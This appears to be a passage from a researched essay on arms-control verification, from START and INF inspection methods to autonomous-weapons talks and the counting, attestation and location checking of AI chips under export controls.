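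The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* let the owner apply the identifying number with its own technology and choose the number's size, so neither side had to let foreigners attach a device to its nuclear missiles. For a missile kept in a canister, the owner put the number on the first stage and repeated it on the outside of the canister. Once the missile was deployed, the number also had to appear on or near the launcher.

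On a visit to a base with deployed missiles, inspectors could read the identifying numbers of the missile they had chosen for a warhead count and of all the spare missiles there when the freeze on movement began. They compared these numbers with the entries the owner had supplied. A missile with no entry, or one recorded at another base, would need an explanation.

The owner could still have painted the same number on two missiles. Inspectors would detect the violation if they saw both during one visit, or found one at a base while the other was at its declared location, but the number would not help them find a second missile kept in an undeclared building. The number on a closed canister was also only the owner's claim about the missile inside.

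An identifier is much harder to copy if it is a random physical pattern. One kind of tag contains tiny reflective particles of an iron mineral, set in clear acrylic. Under light, the particles produce a pattern of bright specks that depends on their positions and angles. Inspectors can apply the tag easily and read it in the field, although lining up the reader is difficult. Another device is a bolt for closing containers of spent nuclear fuel under water. Each bolt reflects ultrasonic pulses in a unique pattern.

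Inspectors can also identify an object by its existing irregularities, such as the fine relief of a weld or a machined surface. They record a small area and later compare the same area with the record. In 2024 IAEA inspectors used a laser mapping system to verify storage casks for spent fuel in Canada. Because this method adds nothing to the object, the owner of a missile or warhead may find it more acceptable. But rust, paint and handling alter a surface, so inspectors need a tolerance that accepts ordinary wear and still rejects a copy.

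### Who handles the instrument last

A seal reader, a camera or a neutron counter is useful only if both sides trust it. The inspectors need authentication, which means evidence that the device measures what it is supposed to and reports the result accurately. The owner needs certification, which means evidence that the device is safe to use on its site and cannot leak secrets. An information barrier makes these needs especially hard to reconcile, because the inspectors never see the measurement they rely on.

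Whichever side last has an instrument to itself can make a change that the other has no chance to find. If the inspectors bring their own counter, the owner will want to examine it in private, since it may contain a hidden recorder or transmitter. The inspectors then can't be sure that the owner hasn't altered it to give false readings. If they take it away to check it, the owner has to certify it again.

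The same problem arises with the people who fit seals. Sweden's planned underground store for spent nuclear fuel will receive sealed transport casks about once a day for decades, according to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*, so sending an inspector for every seal would be a heavy burden. The IAEA lets a facility's staff fit seals or remove them, but not both, so an operator who opened a cask between the two steps would not control all the evidence.

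Even if the two sides build a device together, as Britain and Norway did, they still have to check that the unit in front of them matches the design. This is easier with simple electronics. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser at Princeton built a radiation measurement system around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that ran early Apple computers. It has only a few thousand transistors, and they are large enough for specialists to examine under a microscope. In 1975, no one had an obvious reason to hide a flaw in it that would help a state cheat in a warhead inspection decades later. But old processors are slow, and the supply of unused ones is limited.

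### Choosing between identical units

Inspectors can examine a duplicate of the measuring device instead of the one that measures the secret. The two sides prepare several identical units, and shortly before the measurement the inspectors choose one to use and another to take home and dismantle. The owner can let them take that unit because it has never measured anything secret, and can keep the one used for the measurement.

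With two units, an owner who alters both is certain to be caught if the examination is thorough. An owner who alters one has an even chance that the inspectors will use that one and take the honest one home. More units improve the odds. Suppose there are N units and the owner alters k of them. The chance that the inspectors use an altered unit and examine an honest one is

(k/N) × (N − k)/(N − 1)

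With ten units, the owner does best by altering five, which gives a 28 per cent chance of success. If the inspectors dismantle three units, the owner's best chance falls to 13 per cent, and if they dismantle five, it falls to 10 per cent. Dismantling more cannot reduce it further, because an owner who alters a single unit always has a one in ten chance that the inspectors will pick it for the measurement.

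These figures assume that the examination finds every alteration, which becomes less likely as electronics become more complicated. The owner can use the same method to protect its secrets by choosing units at random and checking them for hidden recorders or transmitters. Neither side should be alone with the chosen unit between the choice and the measurement.

### How START protected the neutron counters

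START I combined several of these remedies. The US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* required the inspecting side to hand over one example of each piece of equipment, except the radioactive calibration source, before first using that model. The inspected party could buy the equipment or examine it, and had 30 days to say whether inspectors could use that model. This gave the inspected party a chance to dismantle a counter that would never be used in an inspection.

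The inspecting side then brought further sets of equipment to the airport where its teams would arrive. The inspected party had five days to examine them and could partly dismantle them, but only with the inspecting side present and without damaging them. Afterwards, the inspecting side could check that they still worked. Up to three sets then stayed at the airport in tamper-proof containers that the inspecting side provided, inside a secure room belonging to the inspected party. New START kept this joint custody in a simpler form. The inspected party could provide the containers, but the inspecting side fitted its own locks and seals, and nobody could access the equipment unless both sides were present.

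When a START team landed, it had up to four hours to examine the containers of stored equipment, choose one set and test it. If all the containers showed signs of tampering, or none of the stored sets worked, the team could use a spare set it had brought, after the escorts had examined it. If a set failed but its container showed no signs of tampering, the inspecting side had to take the set home and explain the fault.

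### The operability check

The test of a counter took place in front of both sides. In this example, an American counter takes 150 seconds per reading, and the readings are invented:

1. With the calibration source at least three metres away, the inspectors take two background readings, of 96 and 104 counts. The difference is 8, or 8 per cent of their average of 100. The limit is 30 per cent.
2. They put the source against the marked centre of the detector and take two more readings, of 33,900 and 34,300. The difference is about 1 per cent of the average, and the limit is again 30 per cent.
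3. They subtract the average background from the average source reading, which leaves 34,000 counts.
4. They divide this by the counting time multiplied by a fixed value marked on the source. If that value is 2, the sensitivity is 34,000/(150 × 2), or about 113.
5. They compare this with the laboratory value written on the detector, which is 130. The difference is 17, or 14 per cent of the average of the two sensitivities. The limit is 15 per cent, so the detector passes.

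The 30 per cent limits detect an unstable counter, and the 15 per cent limit detects one that is stable but wrong. If the background averages 100 counts, two readings from a working counter will differ by more than 30 per cent by chance about once in 30 tries. The rules therefore allowed a third background reading, and the detector failed if that reading did not agree with the closer of the first two.

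A detector could lose just under 14 per cent of its sensitivity and still pass. That loss would make no practical difference for an unshielded plutonium warhead. For the earlier model of a uranium warhead with a depleted uranium tamper, measured from two metres away, the chance of detection at one point would fall from about 92 per cent to about 85 per cent.

The check shows that a counter responds correctly to a known source at that moment. It would not find a hidden alteration that affected only later readings, so the earlier examinations and sealed storage mattered. The inspectors repeated the check at the inspection site. The inspection went ahead even if no detector passed, so an owner with something to hide had a motive to disable the detectors on the way from the airport.

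## Missile launchers, drones and autonomous weapons whose nature is hard to see

In January 2019, Russia showed foreign military attachés and journalists the launch canister of the 9M729, the cruise missile that the United States said breached the INF Treaty. The treaty's ban began at a range of 500 km, and nobody can tell how far a missile can fly by looking at its canister. Even an honest display with a working counter beside it would not have settled the dispute, which was about the missile's range.

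The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports Russia's position that the 9M729 was an upgraded missile for its Iskander-M system. Russia said the missile was slightly longer than the similar 9M728 only because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. Russia also said that the missile flew less than 480 km when fired to its maximum range in September 2017.

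Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said Russia first tested the missile to well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then tested the same missile to less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Each set of tests looked lawful on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

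The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover in its standard design before running out of fuel. A flight of 480 km therefore proves only that a missile can fly at least that far. A missile that burned 1 kg of fuel every 4 km would need 120 kg to fly 480 km and 125 kg to reach the 500 km limit, a difference of about six litres of kerosene. To fly 2,000 km it would need 500 kg, which would fill more than three metres of a tube 50 centimetres across. An inspector who could open the missile and measure its tank would notice the capacity needed for 2,000 km but could easily miss the extra six litres, and an inspector outside the canister could see neither.

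American and NATO officials did not attend the display, which they called a public relations event. They could have learned more by examining a missile they had picked themselves from a deployed unit. But the United States had already concluded from the flight tests that the whole type was illegal, and it insisted that Russia destroy the missiles and their launchers. It gave Russia the coordinates of the tests but did not publish the underlying data, so outsiders could not check its account. Better evidence came in October 2025, after the treaty had ended, when Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 km.

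### The American launchers in Romania

Russia also objected to the American use of Mk-41 launchers on land. The Mk-41, carried on American warships, is a block of vertical launch tubes that can fire several kinds of missile, including the Tomahawk cruise missile, whose range is well over 1,000 km. The United States had installed Mk-41 tubes at Deveselu, Romania, for missile defence interceptors, and was building a similar site in Poland. Russia argued that these were land-based launchers for a banned missile.

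American officials replied that the land version lacked the software, fire-control hardware and other equipment needed to launch a cruise missile, and that it had fired only interceptors, which the treaty permitted. Their argument depended on what the launcher could do as installed, which examining the tubes alone would not have shown.

A week before the canister display, Russian diplomats offered a trade at a meeting in Geneva, according to press accounts cited by the Congressional Research Service. Russia would display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not fly a banned distance. In return, the United States could demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not be converted to fire banned cruise missiles. The United States refused.

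On 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a land-based Mk-41 launcher in California, and the missile flew more than 500 km. Russia treated the test as confirmation of its complaint. The Pentagon said the tested system was different from the one in Romania. The test showed that a land-based Mk-41 could fire a cruise missile with the right equipment, but not that the Romanian site had that equipment.

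In early 2022, according to documents leaked to the Spanish newspaper *El País*, the United States offered to discuss a way for Russia to confirm that there were no Tomahawks at either European site. In return, it wanted similar access to two Russian missile bases of its choice. Inspectors could check for Tomahawks by having tubes opened, but they would have more trouble establishing how quickly the United States could bring some in and make them work. Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later, and the two governments never tried the idea.

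### Counting rules, visible differences and exhibitions

Cold War negotiators often avoided such arguments by agreeing to count a weapon by something visible. Under SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, every silo in two Soviet missile fields counted as a launcher for missiles with several warheads. Some held single-warhead missiles, but the silos looked too similar for satellites to tell apart. The INF Treaty used a similar rule for range, banning every missile of a type if it banned one.

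Rules like these make it pointless to argue about individual weapons, but the two sides still have to agree on what separates one type from another. The rules can also penalise an honest owner by counting its less capable weapons as the more capable kind, which gives the owner a reason to make the difference visible.

SALT II used the term "functionally related observable differences" for visible features that indicated whether an aircraft could carry out a particular mission. A bomb bay too short for a long-range cruise missile would be a good example, because the owner would have to rebuild the aircraft to carry one. A mark that only identifies an aircraft is weaker evidence. The United States added curved fairings to the wing roots of B-52 bombers that carried cruise missiles so that Soviet satellites could recognise them, but this did not prevent other B-52s from carrying the same missiles.

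START I also required exhibitions, where each side showed the other examples of its weapons. Inspectors measured and photographed the weapons, then used the results for reference at later inspections. If a cruise missile came in nuclear and conventional versions, the owner had to show how to tell them apart, and the neutron counter provided a further check.

An exhibition can show that an owner has altered a weapon, but the other side may not accept that the alteration is permanent. Under New START, the United States converted some B-52 bombers and submarine launch tubes so that they would no longer count toward the treaty's limits. In 2018 Russia said that it could not confirm that 41 of the bombers and 56 of the tubes were unable to carry nuclear weapons. The United States maintained that its conversions met the treaty's requirements.

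To check missile performance directly, START I required both sides to share telemetry, the measurements that a ballistic missile transmits during a test flight, and barred them from encrypting it, with a few exceptions. A similar rule for cruise missiles might have narrowed the argument over the 9M729, although a government could still have stopped a test early or loaded less fuel to hide the missile's full range.

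### Missile launchers in shipping containers

In 2010 a Russian company began marketing the Club-K, a launcher for four cruise missiles that fits inside a standard shipping container. The roof opens and the launch tubes swing upright. The United States has since built the Mk 70, a four-tube launcher derived from the Mk-41 and also the size of a 40-foot container. An analyst looking at satellite images of a cargo ship or a lorry park would have trouble telling either launcher, when closed, from an ordinary freight container.

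Measuring the outside of a container doesn't help much, because any 40-foot container is large enough to hold a Tomahawk missile. The container is 12.2 metres long, and the missile with its booster is a little over six. Inspectors could have every container at a missile base opened, but there are far too many in ordinary commerce. Each year, ships carry roughly 180 million twenty-foot containers' worth of cargo, and more than 11 million containers arrive at American seaports, where customs officers X-ray only about 5 per cent. A 2007 law required every container to be scanned before it left for the United States, but the American government has repeatedly postponed the requirement.

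An X-ray would probably reveal a launcher, because a container's walls are thin steel and four long tubes on a lifting frame look unlike most cargo. The owner could surround the tubes with heavy machinery, but the dark patches on the image would give inspectors a reason to open the container. Radiation monitors, which screen nearly all containers arriving in the United States by sea, do not help detect conventional missiles.

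The difficulty is choosing the right container to scan. If officers picked 5 per cent at random, they would have a 95 per cent chance of missing a single hidden launcher. With 20 launchers among the 11 million containers, they would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, they would have to scan about 11 per cent, or 1.2 million containers a year. If one in 1,000 of those scans raised a false alarm, they would also have to open about 1,200 containers a year that held no launcher.

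Customs officers choose which containers to inspect by checking shipping records for suspicious senders, routes and cargo. This works better against ordinary smugglers than against a state that can set up a respectable exporter. A state can also avoid commercial ports by loading the launcher onto its own ship at a naval base. If governments wanted to limit these weapons, they could agree not to put launchers in freight containers at all. Inspectors would still have to find a launcher, but a single discovery would prove a violation whatever the owner said about the missile's range or warhead.

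### Drones under the roofs of cabins

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases. It had hidden the drones in wooden cabins that looked like ordinary cargo, under roofs that opened by remote control. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed perhaps half of those.

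The operation shows that a size limit would achieve little against weapons like these, although no arms control treaty covered the drones and Ukraine was attacking an enemy in wartime. Such a drone fits in a car boot, so an inspector would have to treat almost every vehicle as large enough to hold one. An X-ray of a loaded cabin would have shown rows of motors and batteries, and possibly the explosive charges. But the Ukrainians reportedly prepared the lorries inside Russia, so border inspectors would have had to recognise the parts in a scan, and many of those parts are also used in drones sold to farmers and photographers.

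Human pilots guided the drones over Russian mobile phone networks. Ukraine's security service said that some drones lost their signal and used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route. The service was describing its own successful operation, and its account does not establish how much the drones decided for themselves. Even so, inspectors searching the lorries an hour before the attack could have found every drone without learning how each would behave if it lost its signal.

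### What an inspector could check in an autonomous weapon

According to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026), people define autonomous weapons by what they do rather than how they look. Once activated, such a weapon can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike. Two drones that look identical may differ only in their software, which their owner can change in minutes once inspectors leave.

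Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of its expert group said in September 2026 that the group's working definition depends on what a system can do, not what its designers intended. An inspector would therefore not have to prove intent. But the INF Treaty also limited a capability, and the 9M729 dispute shows how hard a capability can be to establish from the object alone.

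The chair also distinguished between two kinds of order. People may select a particular group of targets themselves, such as one formation of vehicles, or they may give the weapon a category of target and let it choose within that category. A weapon that chooses within a category still meets the definition. An inspector examining a drone in its hangar can't tell which kind of order its operators will give.

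One proposal is to inspect the control hardware. A treaty could require a separate circuit that keeps the warhead disarmed until it receives a coded signal from a human operator. Inspectors could compare the circuit with an agreed design and seal it. They could also check that a drone carried no processor powerful enough to recognise targets. The lack of such a processor would be a functional difference like those used in earlier treaties, because the owner would have to add hardware before the drone could recognise targets.

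The military objection is serious because jamming regularly cuts the link between drones and their pilots in Ukraine, and a weapon that needs a signal in its last seconds is useless without one. Many armies want autonomy for this reason. The hardware for it is also small and cheap, and the same processor may steady the camera or help the drone navigate without satellites. An owner could store the forbidden modules in another building and install them in wartime.

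In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested checking records of human decisions instead. A system of this kind could work as follows:

1. The control station records each attack, including what the operator saw, who gave the order and when.
2. It computes a hash of the record, as in the proposed system for tracking warheads.
3. The state promptly deposits the hash with an international body but keeps the record secret.
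4. The body later selects some attacks, at random or because of a complaint, and asks for their records.
5. Inspectors recompute each hash. If it matches, nobody has changed the record since the deposit.

This protects most operational secrets, and timing alone could reveal some violations. If one operator's code approved 40 attacks in two minutes, that person had an average of three seconds for each. But the hash can't show that the record was true when the state deposited it, or that a human who pressed a button understood what was on the screen. It also doesn't reveal attacks that nobody recorded. To find those, inspectors would need wreckage, satellite images or witnesses, and would then have to establish whose weapon was responsible. During a war, a state might also refuse to show its enemy any record.

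The third approach is to test the weapon under observation. Inspectors could cut a drone's link near a dummy tank and watch what it did. An attack would be good evidence that the drone could act alone, but if it flew home, inspectors would know only that it had not attacked in that test. Software can behave differently in a particular place, on a particular date or after receiving a code. Like Russia's flight of less than 480 km, the test would show something the weapon can do but not the limit of what it can do.

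Inspectors could take a hash of the tested software and compare it with the software on drones chosen at random from military units. That would catch a different version on the day of the visit, provided the drone reported its software accurately, but it would not prevent an update the following week. Armies at war may update their drones every few weeks to cope with new jamming, so the test results would soon be out of date. Inspectors would learn more by reading the code, but if an enemy learned what was in it, they could work out how to hide a tank from the drone or take over its control link.

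In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of serious effort. But they expect the same effort would make rules on computation in data centres verifiable. They attribute the difference to technical limits and severe political barriers, since few armies would let a rival examine how their weapons work.

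These ratings are expert judgements that nobody has tested in a real inspection. They also rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that a treaty might have to cover a state's most sensitive uses of AI. The political finding applies to detailed regulation of how mobile devices such as weapons behave. A cruder rule, such as a cap on the number of large armed drones of any kind, would give inspectors something to count, but it would restrict human-piloted drones as much as autonomous ones.

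### The UN talks in late 2026

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, said that 128 states had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November the treaty's members met in Geneva and gave the group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The United States had proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument.

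The talks have produced little on verification between states. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, contains no right of inspection. Each state would review the legality of its own weapons, test them and investigate incidents internally. States could voluntarily exchange information about their legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

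Some of the draft's rules would still give inspectors something to examine if governments ever let them in. The table pairs four of these rules with the kinds of checks described above.

| Draft rule | Possible check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| People can deactivate the weapon in time | Order it to stop during an observed flight | Later software that ignores the order |
| The weapon stays within a defined area | Fly it up to the boundary | A different boundary loaded for a real mission |
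| It cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention | Compare its instructions before and after a flight | Changes that happen only in conditions nobody tested |
| It operates under a responsible human chain of command | Ask for the sealed record of an attack | Attacks that nobody recorded |

A later draft, from July 2026, went somewhat further by requiring the workings of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Traceability could help investigators reconstruct an attack, but a government can keep traceable records without showing them to anyone else. The ICRC asked for two additions, neither of which concerned verification: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a limit on the kinds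 of objects that other autonomous weapons may attack.

At a preparatory meeting later in September, the chair summarised the final report, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed a definition, human control, risk reduction and accountability, but did not mention inspections. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute, and Russia said that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control.

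Turkey had recorded a narrower reservation before the group adopted its report, saying that the text should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. Inspectors would want this material most if they had to establish from the weapon itself how it chooses a target.

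## Counting and identifying AI chips

An AI chip sits inside a series of containers. A sealed, palm-sized package holds the processor and its memory. A server usually holds eight of these packages, and a large data centre has thousands of servers in racks. An inspector walking through the building can count the racks but would have to open the servers to count the packages. Even then, the inspector could not see whether the silicon inside each package matches its label.

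Inspectors also need to know whether an owner might understate or overstate how many chips it has. If a treaty limits chips, a cheat will hide extra ones. Under American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, a dealer who has secretly resold chips wants inspectors to believe they are still there. An inspector who identifies a particular chip in Malaysia knows that it is not in China, much as INF inspectors ruled out an SS-20 by identifying an SS-25.

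*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of what inspectors might do. It lists ten methods, sorted by whose cooperation each needs. A state can use satellites, customs records and informers on its own. It needs another state's permission to inspect data centres, chip factories and AI developers, and chip makers' help with anything built into the hardware. At a data centre, inspectors would compare chip identifiers with the declared inventory, add up the site's computing power and look for tampering. The paper also describes ways to evade each method, such as hiding hardware or doctoring logs, but it does not test the methods.

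### What a declaration would list

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have since drafted a whole treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects human extinction if anyone uses today's methods to build AI much smarter than people.

Under the draft, each state would give an international body a register of its larger groups of chips. The register would list each group's location, the type and number of chips, how they are connected, and serial numbers or other identifiers where these exist. The state would update the register every 90 days. It would also announce any transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so an owner could not remove a working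 chip from the register by claiming it was broken.

| Declared entry | Possible check | State of the method | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Walk the floor, compare power and cooling with the declaration | Possible now | Chips in storage or at another site |
| Number and type of chips | Count racks, open sampled servers | Export inspectors already check chips on site | Replica servers |
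| Serial numbers | Read labels, then have the chip prove its identity | Works on some recent chips | A stolen identity key |
| Interconnections | Trace cables and switches in sampled racks | Possible now | Rewiring after the visit |
| Contents of the package | X-ray, speed test or dissection | Proposal for treaty use | Small changes to the circuits |

Chip types matter because newer chips do far more work. Analysts often convert chips to "H100-equivalents" by dividing a chip's peak number of operations per second by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that this measure leaves out memory and software, which also affect what a chip can do. Inspectors can't count H100-equivalents, so a register needs to list the chip models and how many there are of each.

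### From the power supply to the package

Suppose an owner declares 10,000 H100s at a site. With eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, inspectors should find about 313 racks. Each H100 draws 700 watts, so the chips alone need 7 megawatts (MW), and the other equipment adds to that. If the site has transformers and cooling for 30 MW, the owner has to explain the spare capacity, which might be for a planned extension.

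Power capacity limits how many chips a site can run at once, but stored chips use no power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that estimating the number of chips from power capacity is also difficult if a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds.

Inspectors would then open some servers. To find a violation affecting 1 per cent of the chips, they would need to check about 300 chips, based on the earlier sampling calculation. Each chip should come from a different server, because someone cheating is likely to replace whole servers. If each check took ten minutes, five pairs of inspectors would need ten hours. The owner might also have to interrupt customers' work.

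A serial number on a label is weak evidence. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the defendants allegedly fooled an inspection by setting up non-working replicas of servers they had already shipped, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports the prosecutors' claim that about $510 million of servers went to China in a few weeks of 2025. No court has ruled on these allegations.

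An inspector can expose a replica by switching it on and asking the chip to prove its identity, a process called attestation:

1. The inspector sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it.
3. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records.

An empty case cannot produce a response, and a recording of an earlier response would contain the wrong number. But MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from a current chip. A state that did so could put the key in another device and send the real chip elsewhere.

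Researchers have proposed using a chip's physical quirks as a second form of identification. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes timing the responses of a chip's processing units, which produces a pattern specific to that chip. Someone has to record the pattern while a trusted party holds the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) also proposes identifying chips by fingerprint.

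To confirm a chip's type, inspectors could X-ray the package and look for the large stacks of memory beside the processor that distinguish today's AI chips. They could also time a standard calculation. A slower substitute could not finish in time, but an owner could make a fast chip run slowly, so the test shows only that the chip can run at least as fast as it did.

Opening the package and examining the silicon destroys the chip. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, dissecting ten would cost around $300,000. Inspectors still could not check every circuit for a hidden change, because an H100 has about 80 billion transistors, compared with a few thousand in the 6502 processor that Princeton researchers chose for its simplicity.

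### Checking chips from a distance

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export controls, has too few staff to visit every buyer. Avellar and Grunewald therefore look for checks that BIS could introduce within about a year. An auditor could direct a video tour, asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. American observers used baggage tags in a similar way at Sarov, but software can now generate convincing fake video in real time.

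They also suggest picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If a dealer had resold 10 per cent of a large stock, 30 requests would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. A smuggler might fly a few back from China in time, but would first have to remove them from the buyer's servers. The burden on honest owners would be small. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults.

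A "ping" can check a chip's location without anyone shipping the chip. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 km. The chip is therefore within 1,000 km of the server and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since the signal may have taken a long route or the owner may have delayed it.

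Avellar and Grunewald warn that a cheat could use a fast private cable to make a chip seem closer than it is. This works if the software assumes ordinary internet speeds when it converts signal delay into distance. Assuming the maximum speed in fibre prevents this, but gives a looser limit on how far away the chip could be. A cheat could also take over the server that does the timing, or use the chip's stolen key to answer from a nearby device.

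Avellar and Grunewald cite modest cost estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. However, chips in a crate or warehouse can't respond to the servers, so smugglers could divert them before anyone installed them.

### Nvidia's tracking and the Chip Security Act

Customers can install Nvidia's free program, Fleet Intelligence, on their servers to monitor their chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the program works on Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but does not support attestation on Hopper chips, which include the H100.

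Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that in November 2026 Nvidia began requiring the program for Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status. On 30 November it extended this to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the program covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery. Nvidia has not given a date for the requirement or explained how it will check locations during audits.

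Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

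The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed by 42 votes to 0 in March did not require companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress still has to pass. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If a company can choose inventory monitoring, the law may produce better records without any independent evidence of where the chips are.

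### Chips outside the declared sites

Even an accurate count at every declared site would miss undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the company that owns them. They could probably trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Fleet Intelligence covers the equivalent of about one in 200 of the total.

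Some of the missing chips are in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents there through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. The American think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, also by extrapolating from known cases.

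Customs records offer a partly independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, though the two countries may also record some shipments differently.

A seller's own count is less convincing. An investigation linked Megaspeed, a Singapore company, to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating the company over suspected diversion, and it denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's chips and "counted every one". Outsiders can't assess that count without knowing whether Nvidia identified individual chips, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in the result.

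A large data centre would be harder to hide than a crate of smuggled chips, because satellites can photograph its substations and power lines and detect its heat. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an owner could still hide one by building it underground, putting it inside a power plant or pumping its heat into a large body of water. Scher and colleagues would therefore inspect other sites that use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters. Baker and colleagues propose checking declared data centres for hidden rooms and searching the records of companies that supply specialised data-centre equipment.

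Satellites might miss an underwater data center, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance that hiding them underwater would not be easy. Such a site would be easiest to detect during construction, because few factories make the pressure vessels and analysts can track the ships that lay power cables.

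People who build or run a secret site may also report it. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected from chip smugglers, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Such rewards could work well against companies, but employees of a secret government project would run far greater risks, and there would probably be no fine to fund their reward.

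*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that even with all these methods, inspectors could not completely rule out a hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger site would be hard to conceal.

### Monitoring chip factories

Inspectors could avoid much of this search by recording chips as factories make them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and probably makes most AI chips at only two or three plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it already accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the United States, which could serve as a model.

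Inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore anything shorter than 14 metres, but an AI chip is small enough for a worker to carry out of a factory in a pocket. Monitors at a chip factory would therefore have to keep accounts of what goes in and comes out. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a plant's maximum output from its floor area or its number of chip-printing machines, but such an estimate would be too rough to detect a small diversion.

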